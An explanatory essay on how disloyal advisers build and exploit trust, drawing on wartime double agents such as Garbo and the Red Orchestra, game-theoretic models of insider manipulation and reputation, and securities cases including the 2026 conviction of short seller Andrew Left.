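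Historians disagree about how much difference Garbo made. HistoryNet gives the usual account, in which his reports convinced Hitler that Normandy was a diversion, and then questions it, citing Mary Kathryn Barbier's book *D-Day Deception*. His influence is hard to measure because, as English Heritage explains, the planners had learned to build a deception on what the enemy already expected. Calais was the shortest crossing, and many German commanders expected the invasion there before Garbo said anything about it. The stronger that expectation was, the easier his task was and the less of the result he can have caused.

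The case is therefore good evidence that a government will save a trusted source for its most important occasion, but weaker evidence of how much that trust was worth. G(T) in the formula should include only what the lie gained beyond what the Germans would have done anyway.

### The captured radios of the Red Orchestra

Germany had tried a similar deception on the Soviet Union. "Red Orchestra" was the German name for Soviet spy networks in western Europe that reported to Moscow by radio. German units located the transmitters, captured operators and code books, and kept sending messages as if nothing had happened. Heinz Pannwitz, a German police officer, took charge of the operation in Paris in 1943. The CIA's *CARETINA's History of the Sonderkommando Rote Kapelle* (1959) contains the account he later wrote for the agency, which code-named him CARETINA.

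Pannwitz estimated that 90% of the reports were factual, though he added that some stayed true for only a few days or weeks. The radios showed him what Moscow was asking, but he also used them to send Moscow a mix of accurate and slanted reports about the Western Allies. He believed Germany could survive only if its enemies quarrelled, and he hoped the reports would split the alliance.

His team worked hard to be believed. They used a captured Soviet officer known as Kent to direct a French resistance leader, Paul Legendre, who thought he was working for Moscow. To remove any doubts Legendre had about Kent, they had Legendre's wife released from the Ravensbrück concentration camp. According to the CIA's *CARETINA's Report on the German-Controlled Internal Communist Party Radio Network in France* (1959), which includes a further account by Pannwitz, Legendre almost worshipped Kent afterwards.

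The alliance nevertheless held until Germany surrendered. Pannwitz then travelled to Moscow with Kent, and the Soviet authorities imprisoned him for more than ten years.

Kent may not have deceived Moscow at all. A British study written just after the war argued that he and Leopold Trepper, another captured Soviet officer, had secretly warned Moscow through the French Communist Party while they appeared to cooperate with the Germans. If so, Moscow knew that the Germans were writing the messages. The CIA thought the best evidence for this theory was Kent's willingness to return to Moscow with his German controller, which the British study did not cover. Returning would have been a strange choice if he had really worked for Germany for two and a half years. But the agency saw other possible explanations, including that Kent expected Moscow to excuse him because the true intelligence was valuable.

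Pannwitz rejected the theory. He believed his men had found or controlled nearly all the transmitters that Kent and Trepper could have used. He also pointed out that after Trepper escaped, Moscow told the French party to have nothing to do with him and warned it of a German provocation. The CIA thought the British theory would be weaker if Pannwitz was right about how far the Germans had penetrated the party, but it noted that he was writing from memory, without files, and wanted to show the Gestapo in a better light.

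The CIA suggested that the high share of true reports might explain why Moscow stayed in contact even if it had begun to suspect German control. Even a suspicious listener can use true reports. On this reading, Pannwitz gave an enemy good intelligence for about two years and got nothing in return.

The scheme had a weakness even if Moscow trusted the radios completely. Axelrod points out that the stakes of an occasion depend on how relevant the resource is to it. A trick that involves tanks is of little use in a battle between aircraft, however important the battle. Garbo's lie only had to keep an army where it already was for a few weeks. Pannwitz needed the Soviet government to turn against allies it was relying on to win the war and knew about from many other sources. No report from Paris was likely to achieve that, even from a trusted source.

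### Why double agents do not last

Pannwitz also had trouble keeping his radio links. The CIA's second document records that he let the links from Belgium and the Netherlands go silent because of too many arrests there, and that he had to give up Trepper's link after the escape. His men tried for three or four days to continue the messages of another captured operator, but they received only a short reply telling them to wait, and they stopped for fear of a trap. None of these sources had told a decisive lie before it was lost. The formula represents such losses as a value of P below 1.

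Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026), in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, try to explain where that risk comes from. In their model, two rival agencies force one person, the mole, to work for both. He lasts only while each agency's beliefs about him stay within certain limits, which the paper calls a corridor of survival. If either agency concludes that he is not worth keeping, the arrangement ends.

Galiani and Mettola La Giglia show that such an arrangement can exist but must eventually collapse, for three reasons. First, the agencies keep learning about the mole. One of them learns by using him, because his effort depends on where his loyalty lies and because it can trace some of what he does. Second, the risk of discovery accumulates. With a 90% chance of surviving each year, for example, he would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Third, the model has a final date, and as it approaches,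 everyone has less future cooperation to protect. The mole's expected survival time depends on how well the agencies monitor him, how severely they punish betrayal and what it costs to protect him, and it falls exponentially as the number of rival agencies rises. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia consider these results consistent with historical patterns from Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, to the mole hunts of the Cold War.

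Their mole acts under compulsion, unlike a disloyal adviser who wants to deceive. But if P falls as the listener learns, an adviser waiting for a major opportunity should become less patient. In the die example, a fall in P from 1 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 4 to 2. Closer monitoring may therefore help a listener even when it does not catch the adviser, because it gives him a reason to deceive her sooner, on something less important. It also makes him more likely to lie on matters he would otherwise have reported truthfully.

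### When someone sets the stakes

In many relationships, one party can decide how much depends on each step, though an intelligence officer can't decide when the enemy will invade. Axelrod notes in a footnote that the people who write a treaty can sometimes divide it into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that neither side ever has enough to gain to make a surprise violation worthwhile. His examples are staged troop withdrawals and some arms-control agreements.

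Dividing a treaty into stages can reduce what a country gains by cheating. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to a country if both sides carry it out, and the country could gain 30 by cheating on the whole treaty at once. If everything happens on one day, it cheats. Suppose instead that the treaty has ten equal stages, each worth 1 if the country complies and 3 if it cheats, and that the other side can withdraw after any violation. Cheating at the first stage would gain 3 but lose the remaining nine stages. The country does best to comply nine times and cheat only at the last stage, where it gains 3 instead of 30. The drafters could reduce that gain further by making the last stage very small.

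This depends on the country wanting the treaty to succeed. In Sobel's game, equal stakes remove the disloyal adviser's reason to wait, but they don't make him honest. The listener still benefits, because he betrays her on a matter no larger than any other. But the matters that most attract a deceiver are often the hardest to divide. The Allies were going to make one main landing in France, so the Germans could not test Garbo on a small part of it first.

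Unequal stages are sometimes better than equal ones. Atakan and colleagues analyse a relationship between a manufacturer and a retailer in which the stakes should rise over time only if the possible conflict b is above 1/2. Below that they should fall, and with b = 0.25 each period's stakes are a quarter of the last. A slightly biased retailer gives up so little by following the manufacturer's advice that even a small future reward is enough to keep it doing so, and most of the business can be done early. Atakan and colleagues have more confidence in the result for large conflicts. When the conflict is small, the manufacturer has to threaten to stop sharing information after one violation, but it might not want to carry out the threat because it would still gain from talking to a retailer it knew to be biased.

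The manufacturer in this model would rather influence a biased retailer's behaviour for a time than expose it as early as possible and then have nothing useful to say to it. Suppose there are two periods, b is 1, and the retailer is biased with probability 0.7. If the manufacturer learned at the start whether the retailer was biased, its expected loss would be 0.875 of the total stakes. With rising stakes and a retailer that has something to gain by behaving well, the expected loss is 0.72.

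An arrangement that starts with small stakes can create a large risk at the end. With b = 1 and ten periods, about three quarters of the total stakes fall in the last period. If the retailer started with a poor reputation, the probability that it is biased will have fallen only to one half by then, and a biased retailer is certain to follow its own interests in the last period.

If an officer already puts the chance that her adviser is loyal at 0.8, a fourfold increase in the stakes from one matter to the next is enough to make every disloyal adviser wait for the larger matter before deceiving her. To discover whether her adviser is loyal, she would need to raise the stakes more gradually, and even that helps only if she can recognise a false report when she gets one.

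## How an insider can mislead a market repeatedly without being found out

One false report proves that an adviser is disloyal only if loyal advisers always know the facts. A company director who predicts a good year and is wrong may have lied or made an honest mistake.

In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Bénabou and Laroque study an insider, such as a director or a financial journalist, who knows more than investors do about a share's value but can still be wrong. A loyal insider always reports what he believes, while a disloyal one may mislead them so that he can trade at the wrong price.

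### One announcement

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal odds, so it trades at $50. The insider receives a good or bad signal, which is right with probability r. He then announces good or bad news, and the price moves by an amount that depends on how much the public trusts him. He buys if the new price is below his own estimate of the share's value, and sells short (sells borrowed shares and buys them back later) if it is above. Finally, the public learns the true value and compares it with what he said.

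Let p be the insider's reputation and q the probability that a disloyal insider announces the opposite of his signal. A loyal insider is wrong with probability 1 − r. A disloyal one is wrong if he passes on a mistaken signal or reverses a correct one, which happens with probability

(1 − q)(1 − r) + qr = 1 − r + q(2r − 1).

With r = 0.8 and q = 0.3, a loyal insider is wrong 20% of the time and a disloyal one 38% of the time. If his reputation is 0.7, the public expects an announcement to be right 74.6% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.62). Good news therefore raises the price from $50 to $74.60, and bad news lowers it to $25.40. An insider with a perfect reputation could move it to $80 or $20.

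A disloyal insider with a good signal knows that the share is worth $80 on average. If he announces good news, he can buy at $74.60 and expects to gain $5.40 a share. If he announces bad news, he can buy at $25.40 and expects to gain $54.60. Telling the truth therefore costs him $49.20 a share, and he will do it only to protect his reputation. With a bad signal, he gains by announcing good news and selling short. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, stress that whatever the insider has learned, he would like the public to believe the opposite.

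### Why an error does not expose him

By Bayes' rule, an error changes the insider's reputation from p to

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − r + q(2r − 1))],

and a correct announcement changes it to

pr / [pr + (1 − p)(r − q(2r − 1))].

In the example, an error lowers it from 0.7 to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.114), or about 0.55. A correct announcement raises it to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.186), or about 0.75. If signals were perfect, the same error would lower it to zero.

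The next table keeps the reputation at 0.7 and the chance of a lie at 0.3, and varies the accuracy of the signal.

| Accuracy r of the insider's signal | Reputation after a correct announcement | Reputation after an error | Extra gain per share from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0 | $82.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.27 | $73.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | $49.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.67 | $16.40 |

An insider with poor information can more easily pass off a lie as an honest mistake, but he gains less from lying because the public pays less attention to an insider who is often wrong. An insider who is right 95% of the time has most of the influence of a perfectly informed one, and he can be wrong without losing all his credibility.

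The insider can also recover his reputation after an error. At an accuracy of 0.8, three correct announcements would bring it to about 0.73, slightly above where it started.

### Many small lies instead of one large one

In Sobel's game, a disloyal adviser who starts with enough trust always tells the truth on small matters if the decisive one is large enough. That can't be an equilibrium when an insider's signals are imperfect. If the public expected every disloyal insider to tell the truth on a small matter, it would blame any error on bad luck. An error wouldn't reduce its trust in him, so he would lie. Disloyal insiders must therefore lie often enough early on that the public trusts an insider less after an error.

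A game with two announcements, much simpler than the published model, shows how much early lying this requires. The insider starts with a reputation of 0.7 and can trade one share after the first announcement and X shares after the second. A disloyal insider always lies in the second announcement if his reputation is at least 1/2. With r = 0.8, this lie earns him $60 a share times his reputation.

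Lying on the first announcement earns him an extra $60 × (1 − 0.6q). But it also cuts the chance that his announcement proves correct from 80% to 20%. If his reputation would be p₁ after a correct announcement and p₂ after an error, that costs him 0.6 × 60X(p₁ − p₂) on average. He is indifferent when

60(1 − 0.6q) = 36X(p₁ − p₂).

For X = 10 the solution is q = 0.21. The two reputations are then about 0.735 and 0.589, and both sides come to about $52.50.

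| Weight X of the second announcement | Chance of a lie on the first, perfect signals | Chance of a lie on the first, signals right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 21% |
| 100 | 0% | 2% |

In the formula for double agents, imperfect signals raise S, the chance that the resource survives being used, and a higher S makes its owner less willing to wait. Imperfect signals matter most when the stakes of different announcements are fairly similar, as they might be for a journalist who recommends shares every week. A disloyal insider will still be patient when the decisive matter is very large.

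A disloyal insider can tell many lies before he loses his reputation. Suppose his signals are right 80% of the time, he lies in 30% of his announcements, and the public knows that disloyal insiders do this. On average, one announcement lowers his reputation only from 0.70 to about 0.67. It takes more than sixty announcements, on average, for his reputation to fall to 0.01, and about twenty of those are lies.

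### What happens in the long run

Bénabou and Laroque conclude that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding him out. This is because, under the updating formula, no finite number of errors can reduce his reputation to zero as long as a loyal insider could have made the same mistakes.

However, the public can become almost certain that an insider is disloyal. Over 1,000 announcements, a loyal insider in the example would be wrong about 200 times and a disloyal one about 380 times, a difference that bad luck could hardly explain. *Optimal Noise in Asset-Price Manipulation* (Law, 2021) summarises Bénabou and Laroque's long-run result that a disloyal insider's reputation eventually vanishes unless insiders can change type for reasons outside the model. The public stops paying attention to him, even though it never becomes completely certain that he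 is disloyal.

If an insider's type can change from disloyal to loyal, the public always has some reason to listen again. A newspaper might replace a dishonest columnist, for example, or a company might appoint a new finance director. Suppose there is a 5% chance after each announcement that a loyal insider has replaced a disloyal one. The insider's reputation can then never start a round below 0.05, and a run of correct announcements can raise it again. A disloyal insider who is still in place benefits because the public thinks he may have been replaced.

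The result also depends on what the insider wants. Mathevet and colleagues study an adviser who always wants the same action, such as a health agency that wants people to take precautions whatever the risk of infection. Even the type of agency that the public trusts sometimes exaggerates the risk, so a false alarm isn't proof of disloyalty. In the equilibrium that is best for a disloyal agency, it reports every low risk as high when its reputation is very high, and people still follow its advice. When its reputation is lower, it sometimes admits that the risk is low, which improves its reputation.

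A very patient agency of this kind gives false alarms at nearly the same rate at almost every level of reputation. If the risk is high in one period out of four, the agency gives a false alarm in about a third of the other periods. About half of its warnings are then true, which is just enough to make them worth following. Its reputation still tends towards zero, but Mathevet and colleagues show that the decline can be slow enough for a patient agency to gain a great deal first.

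Law argues that an insider can keep manipulating a market indefinitely if he can vary how much he exaggerates, instead of choosing only between good news and bad. Suppose a share trades at $9 and he knows it will soon be worth $10. He buys at $9 and exaggerates the news until the price reaches $11. He then sells his shares, sells the same number short, and buys those back at $10. He makes $3 a share, compared with $1 if he had only bought and waited. Investors know that he exaggerates, but his reports still contain enough information to be worth using.

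Law's investors know how unreliable the insider's reports are on average and discount them accordingly, whereas the listener in Sobel's game is unsure whether the adviser is loyal. But when Law lets investors learn about a change in reliability only gradually, the insider does best to exploit their trust, much as Sobel's disloyal adviser does, by making his reports very unreliable in one period before investors have adjusted.

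### Profiting from a true rumour

An insider may not have to lie. In *Rumors*, Van Bommel (2003) considers an informed investor who has too little money to exploit everything he knows. He buys shares and spreads a vague but truthful rumour, and his followers push up the price. Because the rumour is vague, they sometimes push the price too high, and he can profit a second time by selling.

Suppose a share trades at $10 and could turn out to be worth anything from $8 to $12, with every value equally likely. The investor learns that it is worth $10.40, buys one share at $10, and spreads the rumour that it is worth more than $10. His followers bid the price up to $11, the average of the possible values above $10. He sells his share, sells another one short, and buys that one back at $10.40 once the value comes out. He makes $1.60, compared with $0.40 if he had kept quiet. If the share had been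 worth $11.50, he would have kept it.

The followers can profit too, because the rumour is informative on average. The losers are people who know nothing about the rumour and trade for other reasons, such as needing cash.

This second profit is impossible in Bénabou and Laroque's model, where the asset has only two possible values. If those values are $0 and $100, the price can't exceed $100, so true good news can't push it above the share's value. Their insider has to lie to create a large gap between price and value, whereas Van Bommel's only has to leave out what he knows about how good the news is. An investor whose rumours were all true could therefore still have exploited his followers' reactions.

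In *On the Profitability of Rumors*, Gelsomini (2024) added trading costs and other people who spread rumours at random to the model. In three situations, no true rumour can earn the person who spreads it anything. First, random rumours may be so common that investors barely react to any of them. If good news moves the price only to $10.05 and each trade costs $0.10 a share, for example, an insider gains nothing by reversing a purchase. Second, the possible values may all be so close to the present price that no rumour can move it far. Third, the possible values may all be far above or far below the present price, as with a company that will either collapse or succeed spectacularly, so the price cannot overshoot the true value.

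### Listeners who can check

In the models so far, the public has only the insider's word until the true value appears. In *Manipulation and Information Acquisition*, Barbosa (2008) gives investors some information of their own and finds that the insider can then be credible even if he makes only one announcement.

Barbosa's insider trades before his announcement and closes his position soon after it, before the share's true value is known. Suppose the share is worth either $100 or nothing, and he has a good signal about it. His signals are right 80% of the time, investors' own information is right 70% of the time, and they believe whatever he says. If he buys at $50 and tells the truth, their information tends to support what he says. The price rises to $80 on average, so he gains an average of $30.

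If he sells short at $50 and announces bad news instead, investors' own information tends to contradict him. The price falls to about $26.50 on average, so he gains only about $23.50. If investors had no information of their own, they would have pushed the price down to $20, and he would have gained $30, as much as he would have earned by telling the truth.

The insider benefits from this check on his honesty. Investors would react more strongly to his announcements if they knew he would tell the truth, but he cannot convince them just by promising to. Barbosa finds that he therefore prefers markets with better-informed investors and stricter penalties for manipulation. But where regulators may punish honest mistakes as if they were lies, he may do better to say nothing if the penalties are too harsh.

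An insider who can wait for the true value to appear has a much stronger reason to lie. In the example, he could sell short at $50, announce bad news, and, when the price falls to $26.50, close that position and buy another share, which is worth $80 on average. The two trades earn him about $77, compared with $30 from telling the truth. Investors' own information reduces the effect of his lie, but not nearly enough to make honesty more profitable.

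Schmidt reaches the same conclusion about time horizons in *Why Investors Trade on Unverified Rumors*. Short-term traders want a rumour to agree with the news that arrives while they still hold their shares, but long-term traders can profit when the price recovers from a false one. Investors who don't know where a rumour came from may therefore reasonably believe it if they think most people who could have started it are short-term traders. Schmidt found that newspaper reports of possible takeovers were followed by actual bids more often when the target's institutional shareholders tended to buy and sell quickly. This fits the model, although it doesn't show who started the rumours or why.

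### When the insider's own trades give him away

If the public could see that the insider was buying while he announced bad news, it would know he was lying. Bénabou and Laroque rely on earlier research showing that a trader in an imperfectly competitive market can limit how much his orders reveal. *Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) studies how he does this over time. In its model, the informed player makes no announcements. Others learn what he knows only by watching his actions, which random disturbances partly hide.

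An insider's trades gradually reveal what he knows. Suppose he knows that a share is undervalued and buys one each day, and the public knows that someone with the opposite information would sell one each day. The public sees only the total of all orders, which other traders push up or down at random by about ten shares a day. The public's odds that the share is undervalued then grow by roughly 2% a day, and take about 230 trading days to go from even to 99 to 1.

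If he buys two a day instead, and the public expects someone with the opposite information to sell two, the odds grow by about 8% a day and reach 99 to 1 in 57 days. He makes twice as much each day for a quarter of the time, so he earns about half as much in total. Trading slowly is therefore more profitable, as long as he can wait.

Anderson and Smith's full solution depends on a single number,

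ρσ²/M².

Here ρ is the informed player's impatience, which combines the interest rate with the yearly risk that events outside his control end the opportunity. The term σ² measures how much random disturbances hide his actions, and M is the most he can do at any one time. If the number is 1 or more, he acts on his information as intensely as he can whenever the public leans towards the wrong answer. If it is below 1, he does so only when the public is confident of the wrong answer, because the gap between the truth and what people believe is then large enough to be worth exploiting quickly. When the public is less sure, he holds back and mixes his actions so that they reveal less, which preserves the smaller gap.

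The insider's advantage shrinks over time, and he earns most of his profit early. If he can trade without limit and the public starts with even odds, he can expect to earn 99% of the total after a little more than 1.5/ρ years, where ρ is the interest rate plus the yearly risk that someone exposes him. That is about fifteen years with a 10% interest rate and no risk of exposure, and about seven and a half if the risk of exposure is also 10%. The expected time until the public knows the truth for certain is infinite, because he exploits his advantage less as it shrinks.

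The public can shorten this period by investigating, and even a little investigation can be worthwhile when the number is small. The informed player can respond by making his actions harder to observe. Anderson and Smith give the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, which refused to release balance sheets with its earnings statements. If the number is small, he can gain most from such concealment when the public is evenly divided about the truth.

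This model has no loyal type, and its informed player exploits a single secret. Bénabou and Laroque's insider receives new information in every round but gradually uses up the public's trust. Both can profit for a long time because the evidence against them accumulates slowly, and both have a reason to hold back so that it accumulates even more slowly.

### The case for limiting insiders' trades

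Bénabou and Laroque conclude that when the public can't easily verify what insiders say, limits on insiders' trading may be necessary to keep prices informative. In their model, an insider profits from a lie only by trading on the mispricing it creates. If he can't trade, he has no reason to lie, so a regulator would not have to prove that any particular error was deliberate.

A milder rule would require insiders to disclose their trades. Bénabou and Laroque asked whether this would stop misleading announcements. Gelsomini, in *Public Disclosure by ‘Small’ Traders*, examines the question in a model where the trader's orders are too small to affect the price. He finds that a disclosed trade can itself serve as an announcement. A trader who knows nothing can buy shares, disclose the purchase, and sell when the price rises. Someone who often has inside information, such as a chief executive,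 has more credibility to lose by bluffing this way than someone who rarely has any.

The United States also has a short-swing rule, which makes a company's officers and directors give up any profit from buying and then selling its shares, or the reverse, within six months. In Gelsomini's model, this rule stops the bluffing and makes the disclosures fully informative. But it also discourages useful trades, such as a sale that would show investors they had overreacted to the insider's earlier purchase and pushed the price too high.

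Barbosa is more doubtful about strict rules. In his model, investors know how often the insider lies, so they learn something even from announcements that may be false, and prices are more accurate than they would be without the insider. Regulation helps if it makes the insider more truthful but does harm if it silences him. The argument is weaker if investors overestimate the insider's honesty, because his announcements could then leave them worse informed.

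Whether a trading ban would silence an insider depends on why he speaks. Barbosa's insider trades first and then gives away his information to move the price, so a ban would remove his reason to announce anything. A company's directors have to report its results whether or not they trade, so a ban could remove their reward for lying without stopping the reports.

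## What securities cases and market data show

If disloyal advisers in real markets behave like the one in Sobel's game, a fraud should begin with honest advice that earns investors' trust, followed by a lie on a larger matter. Investors should stop believing the adviser once they discover the lie. There is plenty of evidence that people manipulate share prices, but much less that they do it in this order, partly because prosecutors have to prove the offence and have little reason to document the honest years before it.

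### Cases brought by the US regulator

Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, identified 142 manipulation cases in the litigation releases of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, from 1990 to 2001. Most involved shares on small markets outside the main exchanges, such as the OTC Bulletin Board and the Pink Sheets, where trading is thin and companies have to disclose much less. The vast majority of manipulators tried to raise the price. Aggarwal and Wu think this is because restrictions on short selling make it hard to push a price down.

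They compared the manipulated shares with a matched sample of other shares. During the manipulation, the manipulated shares had higher returns, fluctuated more and were more liquid, or easier to trade. Their prices rose throughout the manipulation and fell after it ended. Manipulators who bought first and sold later, as most did, sold at higher prices than they had paid.

A trader makes that profit only if other people start buying before he sells, because his own heavy buying raises the price and his selling lowers it again. Suppose his purchases raise a share from $1.00 to $1.20, so that he pays $1.10 on average. If nobody else buys and his sales push the price back to $1.00, he receives $1.10 on average and gains nothing. If other buyers raise the price to $1.50 and his sales lower it to $1.30, he receives $1.40 on average and gains $0.30 a share.

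Other investors follow the manipulator because they cannot tell whether he is buying on good information or only wants them to think so. His purchase works like a message from an adviser whose loyalty is unknown. In Aggarwal and Wu's cases, the manipulators were typically people who could plausibly have had good information: company insiders, brokers, large shareholders, underwriters (firms that sell new shares to investors) and market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell). Their positions gave other investors a reason to follow them even if they had no record of honest dealing. In Sobel's game, such manipulators would not need to earn trust before exploiting it, because others would already think them likely to be honest.

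Aggarwal and Wu's model includes investors who search for signs that an informed person is buying. Having more of these investors can make manipulation more profitable, because they compete for shares and make it easier for the manipulator to sell at a high price. In Barbosa's model, better-informed investors make an insider more honest. Barbosa's investors have their own information about the company, whereas Aggarwal and Wu's have only past prices, trading volumes and rumours, which makes them a poor check on a manipulator.

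Two cases that Aggarwal and Wu describe separately from their statistics also differ from Sobel's sequence. In 1999 and 2000, a group in China bought more than half the shares of a company called China Venture Capital, and only then began making false statements to the media. The price rose from about 10 yuan in December 1998 to 84 in February 2000, and had fallen to 15 by January 2001. The group's careful preparation gave it control of the shares, not a reputation for honesty. Jonathan Lebed, a teenager in New Jersey, made $800,000 by manipulating shares eleven times through posts on Yahoo Finance message boards, rather than saving his deception for one large occasion.

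Aggarwal and Wu warn that their sample contains only manipulators whom the SEC acted against, who may have been the less skilful ones. They argue that this selection does not undermine their finding that manipulators sold at higher prices when a share was more liquid. The selection could undermine it only if manipulators of liquid shares were easier to catch, and busy trading should have the opposite effect.

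This defence does not address the order of truths and lies. Suppose that 100 manipulators tell twenty lies each, that another 100 tell the truth for years and then lie once, and that the SEC detects one lie in twenty. It would catch about 64 of the habitual liars but only 5 of the patient ones. Anyone who has not yet lied would not be in the sample. The shortage of patient deceivers in enforcement records is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

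### Andrew Left's recommendations and trades

Market commentators resemble Sobel's adviser more closely, because they publish a series of recommendations and investors can see how each share performs. The American short seller Andrew Left published his recommendations as Citron Research. He gained a large following after his calls on the Chinese property company Evergrande in 2012 and the drug maker Valeant in 2015, which *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes as prescient.

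On 1 June 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Left of running a securities fraud scheme and of twelve further counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four others. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, put his profits at $21 million or more between March 2018 and October 2023. The scheme count carries a maximum of 25 years in prison, and the judge set sentencing for 31 August. In late August Left still intended to appeal, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. His lawyer had also asked for a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an outdated form that included a charge dismissed before the trial.

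Prosecutors said Left would take a position in a company's shares, publish a strong opinion that moved the price in his favour, and close the position within hours or minutes. They said he often used options that would expire within days. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put option gives the right to sell at one. Suppose a share trades at $144 and an option to buy it at $145 this week costs $2. If the share rises to $150, someone who bought the share makes about 4%, while someone who bought the option makes at least 150%, because the option is now worth at least $5.

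On the morning of 20 November 2018, Left asked a portfolio manager for an argument that shares in the chip company Nvidia had fallen too far, and whether he wanted to make "some fast money". Left bought Nvidia options and then announced that Citron was buying the shares and expected them to reach $165 before $120. They were trading at about $144. Within two hours, he had sold everything he held before the announcement, at $150 or a little more, for a profit of at least $960,000. The shares rose as high as $154 that day and fell to $144 the next.

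The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026) lists many similar trades. The examples below follow the prosecutors' allegations, but the jury did not accept every charge.

| Company and date | Published view | Share price at the time | Alleged exit | Alleged profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2018 | "long" for the quarter | $266 | 81% sold by the end of the next day | $6.6 million |
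| Twitter, December 2018 | target of $20 | $31 | all closed within one trading day | at least $2 million |
| Facebook, December 2018 | target of $160 | $129 | 89% sold within six hours | at least $680,000 |
| Roku, January 2019 | "uninvestable" | $41 | all closed within an hour and a half | at least $700,000 |
| American Airlines, June 2020 | target of $10 | $20 | all closed within 45 minutes | $340,000 |
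| Palantir, November 2020 | target of $20 | $31 | all closed by the next trading day | $800,000 |

Unlike Bénabou and Laroque's disloyal insider, Left traded in the direction of his published view and then closed his position. Van Bommel's investor does the same with a true rumour, so Left could have profited without misstating anything about the companies. The law firm Fenwick, in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, explains that Left committed the fraud mainly by hiding his trading intentions, rather than his opinions about the companies.

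Prosecutors alleged that he also lied to protect his credibility. After he called the cannabis company Cronos a fraud in August 2018, a television host asked whether he was still as short of the shares as he had been that morning. He replied that he had closed only a "small size" of his position, though he had closed more than 60% of it. In the Tesla report, he answered critics in advance by citing a loss of almost $2 million on Tesla shares as evidence that he did not trade only around his own publications. Prosecutors said he also hid payments from hedge funds, which gave him a share of their profits in return for advance notice of what he would publish.

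### The defence

Left testified at his trial that he had never said anything about a company that he did not believe, and that no law required him to hold a position for any set time after commenting on it. He saw nothing wrong with profiting when a price corrected after he had pointed out an error. After the verdict, he called the case an attack on free speech and found it inconceivable that he could have moved the share prices of such large companies.

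Left had also published a disclaimer saying that he might trade at any time and had no duty to update readers, Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who attended most of the trial, told Institutional Investor. The prosecution answered that Left should have written "will" instead of "might", because he already knew he would trade. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, thinks the judge was wrong to let the jury consider whether Left should have disclosed his plans. In his view, the judge borrowed a rule on half-truths that applies to companies' registration statements, and Left owed no such duty to his social media readers.

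The dispute matters for the models because they assume that the listener eventually learns whether each report was true. Investors could see whether a share reached Citron's target price, but Left's trading records were private, so they could not see when he sold. Those records bore directly on whether he was loyal, while the accuracy of a forecast did not prove it either way. In the formula for double agents, this gave him a high S, meaning that his reputation was likely to survive each use.

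### How far Left's record follows Sobel's sequence

Left had a record of successful calls before the trades in the indictment, and his private messages suggest he saw it as something to exploit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he told a hedge fund manager in August 2018 that he had a "hot voice" in cannabis and a "good weed track record", and suggested taking advantage of it. Prosecutors also claimed that from 2018 he published fewer reports and more tweets with extreme price targets.

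This is some of the best evidence in the case that Left gained people's trust and then exploited it. But it does not show that he made the calls on Evergrande and Valeant in order to deceive people later. A sincere analyst who became famous and then discovered how much money he could make from his fame would have the same record. That analyst's aims would have changed, whereas Sobel's adviser has the same aims from the first report to the last.

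The evidence that he saved the deception for a large occasion is much weaker. The largest profit in the table came from Tesla in October 2018, but prosecutors said the scheme ended in October 2023. Someone following the deceptive tactic would have stopped after one large success, or investors would have stopped believing him.

Left also had less reason to wait than a double agent does. He could choose the company, the day and the size of his position, and cheap options let him turn a small price movement into a large profit. An adviser who can create his own opportunities for large profits is limited by how strongly investors react and how quickly they learn, which makes repeated manipulation of the kind Bénabou and Laroque describe more attractive than a single betrayal.

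There is also no clear sign that investors stopped listening to Left while the scheme was running. Nvidia rose by as much as 7% on the day of his announcement in November 2018, and Twitter fell by up to 13% within a trading day in December. Almost two years later, Palantir closed about 10% below its price when he tweeted. If his credibility had been collapsing, the later reaction should have been smaller. The comparison is rough, because other news also moved these prices and prosecutors picked trades that made money.

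The conviction has made some institutions warier of investing with activist short sellers. Some told Institutional Investor that they would wait for the appeal before deciding whether to continue, because the verdict had increased the legal risk. This differs somewhat from the loss of trust in Sobel's game, since they did not say they had stopped believing the research.

Short sellers have responded by changing their disclaimers. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to start closing a substantial majority of its position when it published a report, and has since added the words "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it had sold lots of shares short just before publication and would buy lots back immediately afterwards. Such warnings correct the impression that the firm will hold its position until the price reaches the target. But a firm can print the same warning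 whether or not it believes its report, so investors can't use the warning to judge whether the firm is sincere.

In a case similar to Left's, a US appeals court revived charges in October 2025 against traders accused of using social media to get people to buy shares while misleading them about the traders' own trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026). Such prosecutions add to the evidence that commentators exploit their followers. To test Sobel's theory, a researcher would also need commentators' earlier recommendations and trades, including those of commentators who were never charged.

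### Stock analysts

Analysts at banks and brokerages publish forecasts for years, so their records are long enough to show whether reputation keeps advisers honest. They also have a reason to be too optimistic, because their employers want to sell shares and win business from the companies the analysts cover. *Advisors and Asset Prices* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2007) cites research finding that these incentives bias analysts' forecasts upwards, that the forecasts move prices, and that individual investors often fail to allow for the bias. Since the bias exists, concern for reputation restrains analysts only partly at best.

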